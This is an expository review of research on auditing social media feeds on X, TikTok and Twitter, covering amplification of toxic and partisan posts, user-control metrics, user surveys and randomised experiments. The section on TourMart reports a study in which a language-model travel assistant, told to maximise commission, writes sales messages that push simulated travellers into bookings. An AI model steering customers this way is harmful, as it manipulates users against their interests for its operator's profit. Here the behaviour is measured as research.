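In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed scripts with a language model. They wrote 14 personas, combining demographic details from US Census data with political types defined by the Pew Research Center. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a persona's description with each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

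The accounts ran on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, beginning on the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona, but many failed X's verification checks, so only 826 ran, with a median of 12 active days. These accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

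A quarter of each persona's planned accounts matched the persona in every respect. The rest differed in one detail that X could see or guess: location, from the internet address; age, from the declared date of birth; or gender, from the display name. The persona's description, which governed the account's behaviour, stayed the same. The quantity they wanted to estimate was

Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π].

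Here π is the rule for behaviour, S is the detail visible to X and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. If s₁ is an age of 55 and s₀ an age of 25, Δ is the change in the expected share of toxic posts when the age shown to X for the same persona is 55 instead of 25. Comparing real 55-year-olds with real 25-year-olds would mix X's response to age with differences in how the two groups use the app.

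GPT-4o does not have to imitate people perfectly for this to work. If it likes too many posts in every condition, the excess roughly cancels out when one condition is subtracted from another. The comparison between the two feeds is more vulnerable, because odd behaviour may change what the For You feed shows. The accounts opened the replies to 57% of the posts they processed, liked 6% and followed only 13 new authors between them, and few people read that way. If X counts opening the replies as a sign of interest, it may have started showing these accounts more posts that start arguments.

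### What the accounts saw

To compare the feeds, Morosini and colleagues calculated the share of each kind of post in each feed, averaged over days and then over accounts. The amplification ratio is

A = (r_FY / r_FOL − 1) × 100%,

where r_FY is the average share in the For You feed and r_FOL the average share in the Following feed. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
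|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% (13.1 to 24.5) | +8.7% (2.1 to 17.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% (50.4 to 109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to 12.0) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% (26.6 to 46.6) | +25.8% (14.7 to 43.1) |
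| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% (−12.8 to −9.0) | +38.4% (30.3 to 46.8) |

Toxic posts rose by the largest percentage, but political posts gained a larger share of the feed. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, which is one or two more in every hundred posts. Political posts rose from 38.0% to about 43.4%, which is more than five more in every hundred.

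X amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups of accounts, but did not detectably amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts. This is not what we would expect if X were only giving people more of what they agreed with. On the accounts' first day, the For You feed already had 48% more polarising posts than the Following feed. The figure fell to 33% over the first week and then held steady, so most of this effect can't have come from weeks of learning about each account.

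The large difference in toxicity between the two groups is ambiguous because each group's result is measured relative to its own Following feed. Suppose 5.4% of posts in the For You feed were toxic for both groups, but the Following feed was 3.0% toxic for left-leaning accounts and 5.6% toxic for right-leaning ones. The share of toxic posts would then be 80% higher in the For You feed than in the Following feed for left-leaning accounts and 4% lower for right-leaning ones, which is close to the actual results. The difference between the groups would come from the accounts they followed.

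The intervals may also be too narrow. Morosini and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, and this technique tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few to resample.

Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had little consistent effect. Of 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Making an account appear older raised the gap in toxic posts between the feeds by 0.8 percentage points, and giving it a more urban location cut the gap in polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

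Averages can hide effects in opposite directions. Of 252 effects for individual personas, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For all six kinds of post, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero. X may therefore respond to a user's apparent gender or location by showing one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer. The effects of apparent age were largely limited to toxic posts and to how many followers the posters had. Morosini and colleagues treat the results for individual personas as exploratory, which seems right because each group had at most 20 accounts.

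### Judgements inside the labels

How the auditor defined "toxic" and "polarising" partly determines whether an increase in such posts is proof of harm. Readers may assume it is, because both words imply disapproval.

Morosini and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify, a program that scores text for abusive language, and counted any post scoring above 0.5 as toxic. They defined a polarising post as one that distinguishes between social, political, religious, sexual or racial groups and presents them as in moral conflict, for instance as victims and oppressors. A post accusing segregationists of oppressing black Americans would meet this definition, so a feed that spread the message of a civil rights movement would count as amplifying polarising content. An auditor can count such posts without taking sides, but she needs a further argument to call an increase in them a fault.

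Labels for misinformation also involve judgements. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that there is no agreed definition of misinformation for individual claims, and that platforms first rank new posts before anyone has checked them. They label a post by the credibility of the website it links to. This measure counts accurate stories from disreputable sites as misinformation and misses false ones from respected newspapers.

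Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking code and ran it in a simulation rather than using test accounts. The simulation was based on posts about the 2024 election and let them change one part of the ranking at a time. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions, and replies and quotes as slow, thoughtful ones. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage without lowering total engagement. But "thoughtful" is also too generous a label, because it covers angry replies to politicians the user dislikes.

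### How the baseline shapes the finding

A time-ordered feed of followed accounts is neutral only in the sense that neither a post's content nor the user's predicted reaction to it affects its position. The feed still gives more space to accounts that post more often, and it depends on which accounts the user has chosen to follow.

In the X audit, each persona picked the accounts on that list before the experiment from those that X suggests to new users, and hardly changed the list afterwards. X's recommendations therefore influenced both feeds in the comparison. The Following feed contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, even though most personas leaned left. X's suggestions may explain this, or right-leaning accounts may have posted more often. If the suggestions favoured the right, the comparison understates how much X as a whole promoted right-leaning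 posts.

The two feeds also draw on different pools of posts, because For You includes posts by strangers. Morosini and colleagues therefore say their ratio measures the full change from switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. Polarising posts made up about 18.5% of the For You feed. If they had made up 22% of all the posts X considered for that feed, the ranking would have reduced their share by about 16% compared with a random selection from that pool. That comparison would be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to change the ranking model, while the published figure would be more useful to a user deciding which tab to open.

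In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared accounts with opposite politics rather than using a time-ordered baseline, because TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Over 27 weeks they completed 323 runs with accounts located in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts played up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then played TikTok's recommendations for six days.

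Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, much of it attacking Democrats. Ibrahim and colleagues could judge the politics only of videos with transcripts, about 23% of the distinct videos recommended.

The standard behind these figures is that TikTok should treat the two parties alike. Many people would accept that standard, but it isn't the only reasonable one. If Republicans made more popular videos that summer, a feed that followed popularity would favour them. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore built 48 models of what a feed would show if it relied only on recorded engagement, such as likes, comments and plays. The Republican skew was considerably larger than these models predicted. The researchers cannot tell whether the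 cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

These baselines answer different questions:

| Baseline | What a difference from it can show |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | How a user's exposure changes when she switches feeds |
| Videos the real user went on to watch | Whether relying on recommendations leads to more partisan viewing than her own choices |
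| An account with the opposite politics | Whether the platform serves both sides alike |
| A feed predicted from engagement | Whether popularity explains what the platform shows |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding could easily change with a different baseline. Suppose 60% of the videos a heavy viewer chooses are partisan, compared with 40% of those recommended to her and 10% of those on a new account's homepage. The recommender moderates her viewing if the baseline is her own choices, but makes it four times as partisan if the baseline is the new account's homepage.

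### Measuring what users can control

An auditor can also ask how much people can influence their feeds, without deciding which posts are good for them. Sharma and colleagues propose two measures. Reachability is the highest probability of receiving a particular item that a user could achieve by changing her own feedback. Stability concerns how much another user could alter her recommendations by changing their own feedback.

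Both measures can look forwards or backwards. Forward reachability over k steps is

max E[ P(A_{t+k} = j | do(O_t = f₁(A_t)), …, do(O_{t+k−1} = f_k(A_{t+k−1}))) ],

where A is what the system recommends, O is the user's feedback and j is the item in question. The auditor searches for the rules f₁ to f_k, each giving a response to whatever appears at that step, that make item j most likely at the end. "Do" means that she sets the feedback herself instead of observing what the user would have given. The backward version keeps the items the user actually saw, but changes the ratings she gave them.

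Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who sees almost nothing but cat videos. If rating some of them badly would have broadened her feed, its narrowness does not violate her agency, because she could have prevented it. But if she becomes interested in dogs, and no amount of engaging with dog videos moves her feed away from cats, she lacks control over what she is shown next.

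The paper tests the measures on about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. A simple recommender based on matrix factorisation, which represents each user and film as a short list of numbers, gave people more power to reach films than a more complex neural network did, but it also left them more exposed to other people's ratings. The effect of randomness is less clear. Users gained more reach in the experiments when the system chose less randomly, but the paper's conclusion states the opposite.

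Those gains are ratios, so they can exaggerate how much control a user has. A thousandfold increase might only raise the chance of seeing a film from one in a million to one in a thousand. The measure also assumes that the user finds the best possible strategy, however tedious, so Shirali's listener, who must refuse song after song she enjoys to get calm music, has high reachability if the refusals eventually work.

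Computing either measure requires intervening on the recommender and seeing how its output changes. An auditor with test accounts can try only some strategies, so she can prove that a user can reach something but can't prove that it is unreachable. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by switching bots from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120 videos before the switch rather than 30.

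These measures don't need a welfare objective, but they still depend on a value judgement, because someone has to explain why users should have control. The best argument is that people disagree about what counts as a good evening on a feed, and control lets each person act on their own view. It also allows for people changing their minds, which a fixed welfare score may not.

More control is not always better. A recovering gambler may want betting videos to be out of reach, even when she searches for them. An auditor measuring control would count her impulsive clicks as exercises of it, just like her considered ones. Perfect stability has a drawback too, since a recommender that ignored other people's ratings could not recommend a film because they loved it. Control is probably easier to defend to people with different values than any particular wellbeing score, but an auditor who reports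 a "violation of user agency" is still making a value judgement.

### TourMart's welfare yardstick

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, took the opposite approach and wrote down a standard before measuring anything. His subject is travel assistants built on language models. A booking site earns more commission on some hotels and flights than on others, so its assistant may have a reason to talk customers into the more profitable ones. Liu simulated both sides. One language model, told to maximise commission, recommended a package and wrote a message promoting it. A second model, playing the traveller, read the message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seemed, and how urgent the decision felt. The traveller then accepted if

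(u − p) + m ≥ τb.

Here u is the package's value to the traveller in money, p is its price, b is the traveller's budget and τ is the threshold for acceptance. The term m is the four ratings converted into money using fixed weights, capped at 5% of the budget. Liu repeated the test with the same traveller and package but a plain message that gave the price, the commission rate and any extras. Any difference between the two decisions must come from the message.

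In 143 pairs, travellers played by a Qwen model accepted 7.69 percentage points more often after the sales message (p = 0.003). Twelve switched from refusing to accepting, and one switched the other way. Travellers played by a smaller Llama model accepted 3.50 points more often. Only five of their decisions changed, all towards accepting, which was too few for the planned test to reach significance. A later run with 270 pairs found a statistically significant increase of 2.96 points.

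Because Liu fixed the rule and the main test in advance, he couldn't pick a definition of steering that suited his results. Critics can also see which assumptions they would need to change. Other choices remained open, however. Pairing the same data differently gives 409 pairs and, as Liu acknowledges, changes the size of the effects.

The design gains this clarity by giving up realism. The travellers are language models, the weights are stylised, and nobody compares sites or reads reviews. Liu sampled only packages close to the threshold, where a message could plausibly change the decision, so 7.69 points probably overstates the effect across all customers. He also held the package fixed, so he did not test whether the assistant steers people by its choice of what to recommend.

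Even the plain message was a questionable baseline. The Llama travellers judged packages described this way a far better fit than the Qwen travellers did. In some settings that gave messages more influence, the Llama travellers accepted every package after reading only the facts. Liu concludes that "neutral disclosure" is not neutral, because its effect depends on the reader.

The headline figure also counts changed decisions whether or not they leave travellers worse off. Suppose a traveller accepts a package only when the value she sees exceeds the price by at least 80, and a package is worth 50 more to her than it costs. The plain message raises the value she sees by 10, so she refuses, while the sales message raises it by 40, so she accepts. Liu's audit counts this as steering, but she gains 50 if she would otherwise have stayed at home. She loses only if she would otherwise have found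 something better, and the rule for accepting a package doesn't include that alternative.

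## Surveys of users: stated preferences and values as the standard

Liu wrote the standard for his simulated travellers himself, but an auditor of a real feed can ask its users to supply one. She still has to choose what to ask them. She can show them posts and ask which they want to see, or she can ask what they care about in life and check whether the feed favours posts that express it. Their answers become the reference objective, so she can judge an engagement-ranked feed against something other than engagement.

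### Rating tweets one by one

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and covered the page meanwhile so that nobody saw the tweets before the survey. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, mixed in random order, so differences between the two timelines' ratings can't come from one timeline having angrier or more political readers.

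For every tweet, participants reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right.

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses, outcomes and method of analysis in advance, which stopped them from picking the most damning of 26 outcomes afterwards. Registration also lets readers see what went wrong. The researchers stopped at about 1,700 pairs of timelines instead of 2,000 because they had reached their budget, and a mistake in some of the answer options forced them to reduce a five-point scale for hostility to yes or no. They had also predicted that the ranked timeline would leave readers happier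 and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought Twitter would favour a ranking that made people want to return, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

The effects are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much users' average answers varied in the chronological timeline. Compared with that timeline, authors in the ranked timeline expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and readers felt more anger (0.27 SD). The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each), and they made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked timeline. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

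The difference between the two timelines can seem larger in these units than it was. On a five-point scale starting at zero, authors' average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55, about halfway between "not at all" and "slightly". For political tweets, it rose from 1.13 to 1.44.

Users wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). The ranked political tweets were still fairly welcome. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, they averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for political tweets in the chronological timeline. Moving six ratings in every hundred from yes to indifferent would produce roughly the same drop.

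Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. Users rated it slightly better than a chronological list overall, but worse on politics. An auditor could make the timeline look like a modest success or a failure by reporting only one of these two ratings.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. About 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. This is less of a problem for the political findings, since left-leaning and right-leaning users both felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. But the study only recorded immediate reactions to snapshots of timelines, so it can't show whether the feeling lasted.

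### Rebuilding the timeline from users' answers

If users' answers are the standard, an obvious next step is to rank by them. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, Milli and colleagues kept the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to its author's political opponents. Even with this penalty, a tweet the user wanted to see scored above one the user was indifferent to, so the penalty mostly broke ties. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

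The table shows how the three timelines differed from the chronological one, in SD.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
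| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The last row is not evidence that the new timelines are better, because the researchers built them from the same answers. A fairer test would be to build the timeline from one set of ratings and then ask users about tweets they had not yet rated, as a platform would have to do.

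The stated-preference timeline was much less angry and hostile than Twitter's. It was slightly angrier and more hostile than the chronological timeline because about half of its pool of candidate tweets came from Twitter's ranking. Ten tweets picked at random from that pool would have scored about 0.24 SD above the chronological timeline on authors' anger. Choosing by users' answers reduced the difference to 0.11 SD.

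Most of the drop in hostility came from showing readers less from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues found that the stated-preference timeline had fewer tweets by those opponents and fewer attacks on readers' own side, but not noticeably fewer attacks on the opponents. About a third of its political tweets were hostile to the reader's opponents, almost the same share as in Twitter's timeline, so readers apparently disliked attacks on their own side more than hostility in general.

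Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences may have an echo-chamber effect, showing people more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own race or religion may be an automatic bias that people correct on reflection, whereas favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate. They also warn that twenty tweets is a tiny pool. Users might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but a pool half filled by an engagement ranking probably contained few.

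With the hostility penalty, the share of political tweets attacking readers' opponents fell from 33% to 17%, and the tweets matched users' stated preferences equally well. Users rated tweets on a three-point scale, so many tweets tied, and a platform can order the tied tweets by a second aim with almost no loss on the first. The researchers added the second aim because they thought hostility was bad. Users did not ask for it, and people who enjoy hearing their opponents insulted might disagree.

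### Comparing the feed with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used people's basic values as the standard, rather than their ratings of individual tweets. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and measured how much each person cared about 19 values. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected each person's Following and For You feeds, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts.

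The researchers then estimated whether posts from accounts a person followed were more or less likely to appear in the For You feed if they expressed a given value. This gave one amplification figure for each value. They compared the order of these figures with each user's own ranking of the values, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. If a feed took no account of users' values, directly or indirectly, the average correlation would be about zero.

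The average correlation was −0.150 (95% interval −0.169 to −0.132), with −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. X gave the largest boost to values that Schwartz groups as conservation, such as following rules, security in society and tradition. It demoted caring, dependability and concern for people in general. Epstein and colleagues repeated the study and again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a small positive one for Republicans (0.037). The repeat study therefore supports the gap between the parties, but not the claim that X also works against Republicans' values.

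These correlations describe how the ranking changes the mix of posts, not how well the resulting feed matches users' values. The posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. Suppose a woman values caring more than tradition, and 30% of the posts from accounts she follows express caring and 10% express tradition. If the shares in her For You feed are 25% and 15%, X has demoted caring and amplified tradition, but she still sees more posts that express caring. Stanford HAI, a university institute that helped fund the study, overstated this evidence in the title of its news article, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

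The calculation also leaves out posts from accounts the user had not chosen. This makes it a cleaner test of ranking than a comparison of two whole feeds, but it covers less of what people see on For You.

### Replies as the suspected cause

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people engaged over the next 24 hours. The table shows how well several things matched users' values.

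| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values they thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values. Stanford HAI's article says the study found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, but the first two rows show the opposite for the most common actions. Only Democrats' replies showed the reverse pattern, and replies made up 6.8% of all engagement.

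Replies made up only 6.8% of actions, but they could still matter because of their heavy weight. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2023 ratio that counts one reply as up to 27 likes. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total at that ratio, and about 42% at the August 2026 ratio. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular are caught in a loop of arguing with posts and being shown more of them.

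The study can't establish that this loop exists because it is observational, with nobody assigned to reply more or less. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data. Their engagement dataset is also small. It contains 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies, divided between two parties.

The same paper offers another explanation that doesn't depend on Democrats being angry. The posts that got the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X's model tends to promote whatever is popular, it will promote those posts to everyone, and Democrats' feeds will fit their values less well even if they never reply to anything. Morosini and colleagues' findings lend this some support, since their test accounts never wrote replies and X still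 amplified right-leaning posts to the left-leaning accounts.

Both explanations may be partly true. To separate them, researchers could ask a random half of users to spend a month not replying to posts they oppose, then compare the two halves' feeds. If the loop is strong, the feeds of those who stopped replying should move closer to their values.

### X's answer

X did not respond when 404 Media asked about the study, but Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, did. He admitted that staff had known about the effect of angry replies and said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. He added that this was "no longer true" because the boost for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait to about a tenth.

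Bier's admission is better evidence about the mechanism than 65 replies. Staff could see the predictions and run experiments, and he had little to gain from inventing the fault, though he had more to gain from saying that X had fixed it. He published no definition of ragebait and no data on the fall. The boost may have worked by ranking friends' posts above strangers' provocative ones, which would leave the old incentive in place wherever few friends are posting. His account also doesn't explain why Democrats' feeds fitted their values less well than Republicans' did.

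The platform itself treated the behaviour as a fault, even though the predictor had correctly forecast that people would reply. X must therefore have been judging the result by something other than the written objective. An auditor doesn't need her own theory of welfare to say that X's feed had departed from what the people running it wanted. The admission also weakens the common defence of engagement ranking that users who keep replying to posts that enrage them must be getting what they want, since X's own head of product didn't believe this.

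This does not show that users were worse off, or that X changed the ranking for their sake. Staff may have worried about advertisers, or about users leaving. Bier didn't say how long staff had known about the effect, and a delay of years would suggest that they cared more about getting replies than about reducing ragebait.

### Ranking a feed by declared values

Values can also serve as the objective itself. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that reorders a person's X feed by Schwartz's 19 values. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the user sets a weight for each value between −1 and 1. The score of post p is

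score(p) = Σₖ wₖ vₖ(p),

where wₖ is the user's weight on value k and vₖ(p) is the post's rating for it. The formula has the same shape as X's own, with values in place of predicted actions and the user choosing the weights. For example, a user might give caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post that rates 4 on caring and 2 on power then scores 3.

Before comparing the rankings, the researchers checked that the tool did roughly what users asked. GPT-4o's ratings were on average closer to the consensus of human raters than a single human's were. In a first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by X and one by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked one 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People recognised a feed ranked by caring in 90% of trials, but did no better than chance with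 one ranked by the wish to avoid upsetting others.

A second experiment gave 250 people sliders to set the weights. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one recognised theirs 62% of the time. Few platforms' controls have passed a test of this kind, but the experiments did not measure whether people preferred their feeds or benefited from them.

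For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds with X's order. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of posts:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Tau for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so the two orders were quite similar for a few people.

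Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see is too strong. They reordered only posts that X had already chosen for each user's For You feed, about 210 at a time. X's choice of those posts from a far larger supply may have reflected the user's values well or badly, but tau compares only the order of the chosen posts. The sliders also ignore subject matter. A user who loves cricket and values tolerance will get posts about tolerance, whatever sport they concern, while X's ranking probably takes her interest in cricket into account. So two rankings can be unrelated because they measure different things that the same person wants.

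As a side effect, nearly every value became more prominent in the value-ranked feeds, because the formula rewards posts that express values. A bus timetable or a pun supports none of the 19 values, so it scores zero. A feed ranked this way might fill up with earnest posts that the user agrees with but soon finds tiring.

### Can users' answers serve as the standard?

A common worry about surveys is that people answer to look good. A participant may say she wants careful journalism because she would be embarrassed to ask for celebrity feuds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults said they wanted quality news but engaged with low-quality posts, and that they blamed the algorithm. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers had participants curate news for an invented persona, so they could say what a feed should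 contain without revealing their own habits.

The young adults' explanation may be partly right, though it is also convenient for them. People can engage only with what they are shown, and, as in Shirali's model, turning down a tempting post means giving up something now for an uncertain improvement later. The young adults also clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first, so they probably did not confuse the two.

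Milli and colleagues' results are some evidence that participants weren't just giving answers that made them look good. If they had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they would have turned down tweets that abused their opponents, and they largely didn't. A general tendency to say yes would affect both timelines and roughly cancel out. But the wish to look good would still distort the comparison if it were stronger for political tweets, which produced the most critical result.

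Survey verdicts also depend on how the questions are worded. Milli and colleagues asked several questions about the same tweets, any of which could have served as the standard. An auditor who asked only whether tweets made readers happy would have judged Twitter's ranking favourably, while one who asked only whether tweets made them angry would have judged it unfavourably. Even the question about wanting to see "tweets like" this one is ambiguous, since a user may like the author but be tired of the topic.

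The value studies have a similar difficulty. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then set sliders for the same 19 values. The two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.39. Some of the difference is probably noise, but some of it makes sense because the questionnaire was about what matters in a person's life, while the sliders were about what she wants to read. A nurse who cares for people all day may want jokes in the evening. She may also want to know what a politician who would close her hospital is saying, even though his posts express nothing she values. Epstein and colleagues used life values as their standard, so a feed that met either wish would count as less well aligned with her in their study.

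The result of a user survey can depend on which question is asked. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the question in advance and reporting whether other reasonable questions give the same answer. Twitter's ranking of political tweets did badly on most of the questions Milli and colleagues asked. The political tweets it selected were angrier than those in a chronological feed, and readers felt angrier after reading them and wanted them less. The agreement between these answers is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

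Even honest, stable answers do not measure welfare. Someone who values achievement may ask for posts about other people's success and feel like a failure after reading them. The best reply to this objection is *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, which compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the recommendations based on their ideals and enjoyed them less, but they felt better off afterwards, considered their time better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

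This suggests that stated ideals track something that clicks miss. It does not settle which measure is welfare, because enjoyment fell, and enjoyment is surely part of being well off. Users' reports that they were better off were also survey answers. A person who says she ought to read serious reporting may later call it time well spent for the same reason, that the answer flatters her. Her willingness to pay is less likely to be biased in this way, at least if she has to spend real money.

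A final objection is that people need to see some things they would not ask for. If everyone's feed follows their stated preferences, voters may never see a good argument for the other side. When 404 Media asked Ziv Epstein, who led the study of X, about "value echo chambers", he called the prospect scary and dark. He replied that many people probably do care about seeing a range of views, but admitted he had no data to support this. In his view, deciding what one wants before opening the app is at least more deliberate than training the feed through reflexive reactions.

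Asking about posts one at a time may be part of the problem. Suppose a user says yes to eleven posts from her own side and is indifferent to four civil posts from her opponents. A timeline of her ten highest-rated posts will contain nothing from the opponents. If asked about the whole feed, she might say that two posts in ten should come from the other side. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* did weigh the balance of perspectives across the feed, and they traded trustworthiness against relevance. An auditor who asks about whole feeds can therefore find some of the demand for opposing views that ratings of single posts don't show.

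Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study of X, told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither reward confrontation nor show people only what they agree with, and that they should help mend social disagreements. Many people would share that hope, but some users, asked carefully about the whole feed, will still say they want no opponents in it. An auditor who marks the feed down for following their preferences is judging it by her own view of what public debate needs. She may be right to do so, since a one-sided feed also affects people who never use it, but she should say that she is applying her own standard.

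## Randomised experiments: what feeds do to users

Surveys like these record how people react to posts they have just read, but they can't show whether months of such posts change people. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups afterwards. Because random assignment makes the groups similar on average, any average difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feeds.

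### Seven weeks on X's two feeds

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to keep to one of its two main feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 76% had previously used the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people who had used the ranked feed.

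The table shows the averages for the four resulting groups at the end.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Political priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
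| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of self-reported engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither party allegiance nor affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) detectably changed. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

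These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the effect of using the ranked feed is probably a little larger.

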